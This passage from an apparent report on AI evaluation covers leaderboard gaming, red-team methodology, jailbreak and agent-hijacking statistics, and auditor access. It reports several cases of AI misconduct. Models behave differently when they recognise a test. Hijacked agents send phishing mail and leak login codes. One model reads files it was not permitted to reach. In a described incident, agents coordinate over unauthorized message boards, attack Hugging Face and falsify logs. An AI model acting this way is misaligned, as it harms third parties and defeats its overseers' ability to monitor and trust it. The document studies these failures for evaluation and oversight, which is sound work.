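A developer can also test many versions of a model in private and publish only the highest score. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions. Each score equals the true level plus a random error, so the highest score comes from the version with the most favorable error. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true level.

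A margin of ±10 on Arena corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points, which gives these results:

| Equally good versions | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

Eight points was the distance between seventh and fourth place in the November chat ranking.

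Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March that year, and the researchers saw none from academic labs. They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the copies' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. Arena is right that a 17-point gap is ordinary noise at that stage, but a developer can exploit that noise if it is allowed to publish only the higher score.

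How much this matters in practice is harder to settle. The paper's simulated gains are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 trials with 3,000 votes, in line with the table above. A 50-point gain from 20 versions would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than voting noise can produce at that stage.

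Versions of a model may well differ in how much voters like them. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, argues that choosing the better version is a legitimate use of a ranking, and that only the part of the score due to luck is a bias. That part also shrinks as votes accumulate, because four times as many votes halve the random error. This answers the statistical complaint, but a version that wins because it suits Arena's voters may be no better for a hospital or a law firm, and more votes from the same people won't reveal that.

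Arena also denied favoring large developers. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025.

The paper's criticism of how Arena retires models received less attention. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to voters, but officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating is based on old questions and opponents. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through while the mix of tasks was changing altered the ranks of all four. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

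### Votes for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. If they chose the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time, a wordy model would score 50 points higher than an equally good concise one. That is more than the 45 points between first and thirtieth place in the November chat ranking.

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the ranking, corrected for length and formatting by adding differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley-Terry formula. The method estimates how many votes each feature attracts together with the ratings, so that a model gets less credit for formatting. Arena also publishes the ranking without the correction.

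Correcting scores for length can penalize long answers that are better because they are complete. It also doesn't adjust for flattery or a confident tone.

The voters are also unrepresentative of buyers. Singh and colleagues note that a disproportionate share of them are software developers. In one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

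### Models that recognize a test

Test prompts often differ from ordinary requests. They may be unusually tidy, ask for a single letter as the answer, or describe an office full of invented people. Artificial Analysis tells models in its business-project test that they are in a simulated workplace. If training has rewarded a model for behaving a certain way on prompts like these, it may behave that way in tests and differently elsewhere.

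Recognizing a test probably has a limited effect on a model's accuracy, because knowing that a question comes from a math test doesn't supply the answer, although the model might work harder on it. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable, because a model can refuse a dangerous request in a test and comply with the same request in ordinary use. Assessors can disguise tests as everyday work or compare the results with records of real use, but they can't be sure that a model behaves the same way in both settings.

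### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping questions secret protects against contamination. Artificial Analysis, for example, tests office automation on 657 private tasks. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking for wrong answer keys or a slanted choice of questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide parts of their process. The questions may also not stay secret, because many leading models run only on their developers' computers. An assessor has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them.

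Regularly replacing the questions limits that damage, but someone has to pay experts to write new ones, and scores from different editions can't be compared. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the August edition of the Intelligence Index, which can't be compared with a score from version 5 of the index.

To deal with selective publication, Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 is less strict. It lets developers test several unreleased versions, get the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. If a developer later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy sets no number of votes, but an earlier version, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*,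 required 2,000 new votes when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

Full registration would reveal information about unannounced products, and some developers might test elsewhere. A less intrusive rule would be to publish only how many versions each developer tried. Readers could then discount the winning version's score for luck, though not for tuning to voters' preferences.

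Independent reruns can show when developers have tested their own models under favorable conditions. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran the programming test SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had changed the setup in a way that Reiter thinks could perhaps be justified, but that made comparison with other models meaningless. Reruns require money and computing time, and an outsider who picks a poor setup can underrate a model.

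Confidence intervals are the easiest remedy, since the data needed to calculate them already exist. Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of ±3 in the November chat ranking because it had received 84,188 votes, but a precise score can still mislead if voters reward the wrong things.

### Who pays for the rankings

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2025 it started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026). Its annualized revenue was $30 million in January 2026. The paid service had raised that to $100 million by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

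So Arena's customers include developers whose models it ranks, as TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* points out. Arena raised another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, but *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names none of the developers in the top ten for chat as investors. The investors it names include venture capital firms and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell.

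Arena has an incentive to keep rules that its largest customers like, much as a paid auditor has an incentive not to upset a client. Private testing is the obvious example, because developers gain from it and Arena decides how much of it the public sees. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it also gives the developer conversation data to help improve the model.

Arena also has reasons to get its ranking right. Businesses that pay it for help in choosing a model want accurate results, and a ranking that people stopped trusting would be worth little to anyone. Arena publishes its ranking code and a portion of its votes, so outsiders can check some of its calculations, though not the private trials. Accuracy became more important in October, when Arena added an alignment ranking, which measures how often models take actions nobody requested, credit statements to the wrong source or claim to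 have finished work they haven't done.

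## Red teaming: searching for failures on purpose

A red team tries to make a model fail, whereas the tests behind most rankings give it ordinary work and average the results. The team might try to get weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot, or get a company's AI assistant to act against the company. The testers keep changing their approach until something works or they run out of time, so the result depends on their effort as well as on the model.

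### Planning and grading an exercise

The assessor starts by defining the failure and who might cause it. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model past its safeguards. In agent hijacking, the user is the victim of someone who plants instructions in the email or files the model is working through, leading it to do something harmful. A model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to the other, so the assessor has to test them separately.

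The definition of a failure also has to exclude legitimate use. Security professionals routinely attack their own systems, and a model that helps them hasn't failed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore used 30 cyber requests that all had a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose.

Next, the assessor chooses the testers. Specialists can find failures that take rare knowledge to recognize, but they are few and expensive. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a team from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, with experience in red teaming and expertise in biosecurity. A public competition brings in hundreds of people with different ideas, though few will be biologists.

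Automated testers are programs, often language models themselves, that generate attacks and can learn from the replies. They can make far more attempts than people can. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. However, adaptation matters more than volume. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that both models blocked nearly all the fixed disguises it tried, and that most successful attacks came from programs that adjusted to the models' answers.

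The assessor then sets the same budget of attempts, hours or computing time for every model. If testers can stop whenever they like, they may give up early on a model they expect to be safe and keep going on one they distrust.

Grading is difficult because a model can appear to comply and still give no useful help. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 covered 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models voted on every answer that a first grader marked as a failure. A single grader that wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as failures would produce about 78 false alarms over that many requests, twice the number of real failures from a model that fails 0.5% of the time. The panel can remove false alarms, but it does not review real failures that the first grader marked as safe.

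CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, which a count of refusals would not show. Jailbreaks often made answers from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, less detailed.

The testers report what they find to the developer in private, with enough detail to reproduce it, because publishing a working method before the problem is fixed would help attackers. After the fix, they repeat the original attack and try variations, since a developer can block one wording and leave the weakness in place. They should also check that the model still answers harmless questions, because a model that refused everything would pass every jailbreak test. Outsiders who test without permission may need legal protection.

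### Attempts and attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success grows quickly:

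| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Two assessors could correctly test the same model and report attack success rates of 1% and 63%, because one measured how often a single attempt succeeded and the other measured how many requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. A reader who assumed the figures came from different models would conclude that one was far safer.

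Real attempts are rarely as uniform as the formula assumes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Across five malicious tasks, such as sending a ransom email, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt. After 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%, whereas the formula would have predicted almost exactly 100%.

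Differences in difficulty between the tasks can explain the gap. If attacks succeeded 71% of the time on four of the five tasks and never on the fifth, the average for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, they would almost certainly have succeeded on the four and still failed on the fifth, for an average of 80%. A single average can therefore hide both an attack that almost always works and one that almost never does. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately for this reason, and because a hijacked agent that runs a malicious program does much more damage than one that sends a harmless email.

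The quality of the attempts can matter even more than their number, because weak attacks can make a vulnerable model look fairly secure. In the same project, the best existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for the same model and tried them on tasks they had set aside, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and all 50 worked, according to Fortune (2025). CAISI later measured a 94% jailbreak success rate on an updated R1. The two teams used different prompts and methods, so the drop from 100% to 94% isn't evidence that DeepSeek improved the model.

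Comparisons between models are more reliable when one team runs the same tests on both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt is therefore much less likely to succeed against Astra (8.5%, down from 41%), but the improvement may matter less against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once in ten attempts, and a 65% chance of getting past Sol's in two.

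### What a clean result proves

A red team that finds nothing has still learned something, and the same formula shows how much. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced a clean run:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

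| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

Even 3,000 clean trials allow a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or up to 10,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. Whether the bound is good enough depends on the harm. Ten thousand failures would be a nuisance if they were bad recipes, but intolerable if they were useful answers about making a pathogen.

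The rule also applies when every attempt succeeds. Cisco's 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 94%, so the sample was too small to show that R1 fails every time.

Even the upper bound holds only if the trials are independent and future uses resemble them. Three thousand rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial than to 3,000 independent ones. Attackers look for a request that works and then reuse it, rather than sending a random sample. A prompt that nobody would type by accident in a billion conversations can work every time for the person who finds it and anyone they share it with.

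A model that refuses harmful requests in one setting may comply in another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests it was given, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI had it work as an agent on 10 tasks, developing attacks on known software flaws with up to 300 turns per task, it never refused. Even a large number of clean trials with the first set of requests would not have predicted this result.

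A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a search of more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests. No model reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models recognized the evaluation and acted differently. The red teaming that S. 2938, a Senate bill, would require could have the same problem.

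### CAISI's tests of Chinese and American models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The most secure of the DeepSeek models, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

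CAISI also planted malicious instructions in the material that agents had to read. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow them as those running on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. A buyer would also want to know the underlying rates, since a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports the rates for one task, in which R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

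Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, and some of its tests are private. Still, the difference between 94% and 8% is much too large to be chance, and it is consistent with Cisco's earlier test.

By July 2026 the gap had narrowed on some tests. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with other Chinese models and several American ones. In the first part of its two-part hijacking test, CAISI took 31 publicly known attacks, used a practice set of tasks to pick the most successful one for each model and situation, and then measured that attack on different tasks. Using the same tasks for both steps would have exaggerated the success rate, because the top result is partly luck, as with the best of ten Arena scores. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

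In the second part, an automated red team searched for new attacks on each model. CAISI ran the search five times per model and plotted the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of attacks tried, so readers can compare models after the same number of attacks, such as 10 or 100. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other downloadable models but fewer than the American ones. The first part alone would have made GLM-5.2 look impossible to hijack.

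GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI measured only whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, so a detailed answer may have been wrong.

The setup favored the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with all the protections their developers provide to the public, including separate programs that screen conversations, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any added protections. The results are representative for a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it unchanged, but Z.ai's own online service might do better. CAISI measured only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts, although anyone who downloads it can also retrain it to stop refusing.

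CAISI has since become CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its job still includes leading evaluations of American and foreign systems.

### Hours of expert work, and a public competition

UK AISI often measures how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many malicious requests, and by late 2025 it had found them in every system it had tested. The time needed can distinguish between models that would all fail a pass-or-fail test. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than 7 hours and a new method to break the second, about 40 times the effort.

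The 40-fold figure comes from only two systems and covers biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI found that other kinds of malicious request got through much more easily, sometimes on the same model. The time a team takes also depends on its skill and luck, so it can't be compared with another laboratory's. An attack that takes an expert 7 hours may take a novice several weeks, while someone who finds the method online may need only a few minutes.

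UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship, so buyers can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to attack. The R² was 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their defenses. That is encouraging for the publication route, since a developer that lost customers over weak safeguards could strengthen them.

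The security company Gray Swan hosted another public competition, this one on agent hijacking. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. This is unsurprising given the number of attempts. If they were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000. A model that failed on average once in 10,000 independent attempts would have an 85% chance of failing at least once.

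The number of successful attacks is more informative, and it differed sharply between models. The researchers also tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way around. An assessor who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore tend to overestimate its safety.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, turns test results into grades that non-experts can understand. The first version of its AILuminate benchmark, from December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. It grades each model by comparing its share of unsafe answers with that of a reference based on small downloadable models.

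| AILuminate grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

In the first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received "Very Good" and GPT-4o received "Good". Two models graded "Good" can differ threefold in how often they give unsafe answers. By the rule of three, an assessor would need about 3,000 answers, all of them safe, to show that a model deserves "Excellent". The first version used hazardous prompts without jailbreaks, so its grades are a better guide to how a model handles careless or troubled users than to how it handles determined attackers.

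Buyers can't act on safety ratings if they don't know which product received them. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. But most of its reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

### Flaws that developers had missed

In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. At first, CAISI thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. Then it combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites where they had logged in. CAISI might have reported both flaws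 as harmless if it had graded them separately.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It does not report that CAISI tested the fix.

That summer, UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as OpenAI strengthened them. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some flaws in how OpenAI had configured the product let harmful material pass without triggering its moderation system. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they finished.

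UK AISI had advantages that real attackers lack. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. Such access helps testers find flaws faster, but some of the flaws UK AISI found would have been very hard for anyone without it to discover.

Repeated testing has not eliminated universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks that worked for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched in 2026, a few of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further work to find similar methods. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with the jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated searches, and found it significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol.

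In simulations that UK AISI published in September 2026, Astra tampered without permission with software that other people depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The jailbreak tests could not have revealed this because they covered only what users could get the model to do.

Developers and outsiders also disagree about whether a flaw is real and how much it matters. Soon after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disputed an outside claim that the model had been jailbroken, SecurityWeek reported. An outside tester later saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated its severity as low. It has also drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. An attack success rate doesn't measure severity, so a trick that produces an insult counts as much as one that produces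 a working cyberattack.

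## What outside assessors can see, who pays them and who publishes

UK AISI's unusual access helped it find flaws in OpenAI's safeguards that other testers would probably have missed. Readers judging an assessment therefore need to know what the assessor could see, who chose and paid the assessor, and who could cut the findings before publication.

### Five kinds of access

Developers usually grant access to non-public information through private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms.

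| Access | What an assessor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the product answers the test questions, and which harmful requests it refuses | Whether a model that refuses could have done the task; anything about unreleased models |
| Model without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | Whether the protections work |
| Internal reasoning and logs | What a model did during a long task, and the reasons it wrote down | Actions that nobody logged and reasons the model never wrote |
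| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | What happens inside the model as it answers, and how it behaves after retraining | How the developer trained the model and uses it |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company follows its own safety policy, and what it knows about its unreleased models | Whatever the staff conceal or never wrote down |

If a chatbot refuses to help make a pathogen, an assessor with access only to the public product can't tell whether the model is incapable of helping or safeguards are blocking its answer. Testing a version without the safeguards can show which. If that version's answers are useless too, jailbreaking the public one would do little harm.

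An assessor can have one kind of access without the others. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so CAISI could run its own copy, but having the weights doesn't give an assessor DeepSeek's training records or interviews with its engineers. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't get the weights, the training records or the interviews.

Developers have real reasons to limit auditors' access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary paid access can let someone extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

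### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much trust an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. At AAL-4, the highest level, they can rule out that the company deceived them about anything important.

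Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the highest level assessors had reached in practice as of January 2026. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI and want the leading companies to move soon to AAL-2, which requires assessors to see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor today can therefore find that a developer's claims fit the evidence provided, but can't rule out that the developer selected that evidence to mislead.

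The scale would stop a company from advertising a light review as a thorough one, if someone independent checks the grade. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. They would benefit from more demand for audits, but they would also have to meet the stricter standards they recommend.

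### What more access is worth

Goyal and colleagues compared three resources an auditor might ask for: more access to the model, more questions to put to it, and more computing power to analyze the answers. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe received only the information its level of access allowed, and the researchers checked its verdict against the known truth. They then varied the three resources together and looked for combinations that produced equally good audits.

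| Audit task | Models audited | Questions allowed | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Questions and computing power, more than access |
| Detect whether the developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to the model's internals, decisively |
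| Detect lies in a model's replies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first step inside the model; questions and computing power helped modestly |

A simple calculation shows why questions matter so much for the fairness task. Suppose an auditor sends a lending model 50 applications from each of two groups, and it approves about half of them. The standard error of the gap between the two approval rates is

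√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points, which is enough to hide serious discrimination. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to 1 point. The auditor gets that improvement without ever looking inside the model.

The manipulation task is different because a substituted answer is a real output of the same model and can look normal. The auditor needs to see what the model did with the actual question. Collecting more of the same answers may only give a dishonest developer more chances to substitute one.

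When the lie-detection probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

Assessors and developers could use these findings when they negotiate access. A company that won't open up its model could offer a fairness auditor 100 times as many queries, and the auditor should probably accept. The same offer would be poor for an auditor who suspects the company of doctoring its answers. The measured trade-offs between queries and access may not hold for leading models, since two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers. A better-designed probe might also do more with the same resources.

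The experiment left out company records and interviews, which are harder to replace. Assessors could not have learned what happened inside OpenAI in July 2026 by querying a public chatbot, no matter how many queries they ran.

### The Hugging Face investigation

That month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents undergoing a security test found an unauthorized way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

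OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It also let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' access and its limits in unusual detail.

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. For that visit and the next, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can show what an attack looked like, but not how typical the behavior was. After the investigators raised the gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Excluding duplicates, they had about 1,300 transcripts,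 along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

The larger dataset led them to expand and revise their report. For example, they had assumed that a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it belonged to one of the agents coordinating the work. If they had published after the planned two days, the report would probably have included the mistake.

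The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a single 3-million-token transcript takes about 150 hours to read. Three investigators working eight hours a day for six days have only 144 hours in total.

The outside assessors gave most of the reading of the 1,300 transcripts to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied free computing credit, and the assessors used roughly $400,000 of it. OpenAI also raised the speed limit on their analysis from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, one pass through all of them would have taken about 98 minutes at the old limit and 10 at the new one. OpenAI also had to switch off safeguards that had initially interfered with the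 analysis of hacking transcripts.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. Wijk and colleagues expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked on the analysis, was also one of the models under investigation. The investigators checked its work by hand where they could, but they still depended on the assessed company's own product to identify what to look at.

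The missing access limited the conclusions in several ways:

- The investigators couldn't question the prototype behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. They had to request data, although OpenAI supplied more on several occasions, and they interviewed nine of its researchers.
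- OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its repairs would be effective.

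Even the logs were not fully trustworthy, because the agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but successful larger-scale tampering might have left no trace.

The investigators' evidence is strongest on the scale of the incident. They drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and concluded from this that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Their account of what the agents were trying to do is less certain because it relies more on extracts that an AI system selected and summarized. They did not examine OpenAI's other models or its repairs, so they offer no assurance about either.

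According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a deeper inquiry would involve searching the training data for similar incidents. Investigators might also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared. This would take far more than six days, and the developer would have to share some of its most closely guarded material.

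### A low risk and an inadequate report

METR had much less access when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight".

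The assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training. They found the report's evidence about the models' aims "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These judgments are compatible. A model would have to be both able and inclined to cause a catastrophe, so good evidence that it isn't able justifies a low risk rating even if nobody knows its inclinations. But this argument weakens as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

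The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. A customer who had only the public version, however carefully they read it, would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Even modest access can therefore change an assessor's mind on a specific point. However, the reviewers could not independently check whether Anthropic's internal examples were representative.

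### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Auditors who depend on a company's fees have the same incentive as Arena to avoid upsetting their customers. The best experimental evidence of this comes from environmental audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that measured their pollution.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system there. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual arrangement, while for the other the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

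Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, a common form of air pollution. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The plants' response gives some hope that honest testing can change how companies behave. But Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that accurate reports showed to be in violation, and published AI tests usually carry no such legal threat. The researchers also introduced the main changes together, so it is hard to tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fund or the repeat measurements.

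AI assessments are also harder to check than smokestack measurements. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, and a second team could rerun a benchmark in much the same way. But that team might reasonably disagree with METR about whether a company's evidence is adequate. If the developer gave the second team the same access, it would still catch a misread transcript or an unsupported claim.

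METR's standard policy is not to take payment from developers, and it took none from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. However, METR says that AI companies have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. A developer that fell out with the organization could make METR's other work harder by withdrawing this support. Developers also still decide whether to invite an assessor at all.

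Wijk and colleagues write that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by their conclusions. Assigning assessors randomly and paying them centrally would not remove this worry if the company could still refuse the next visit.

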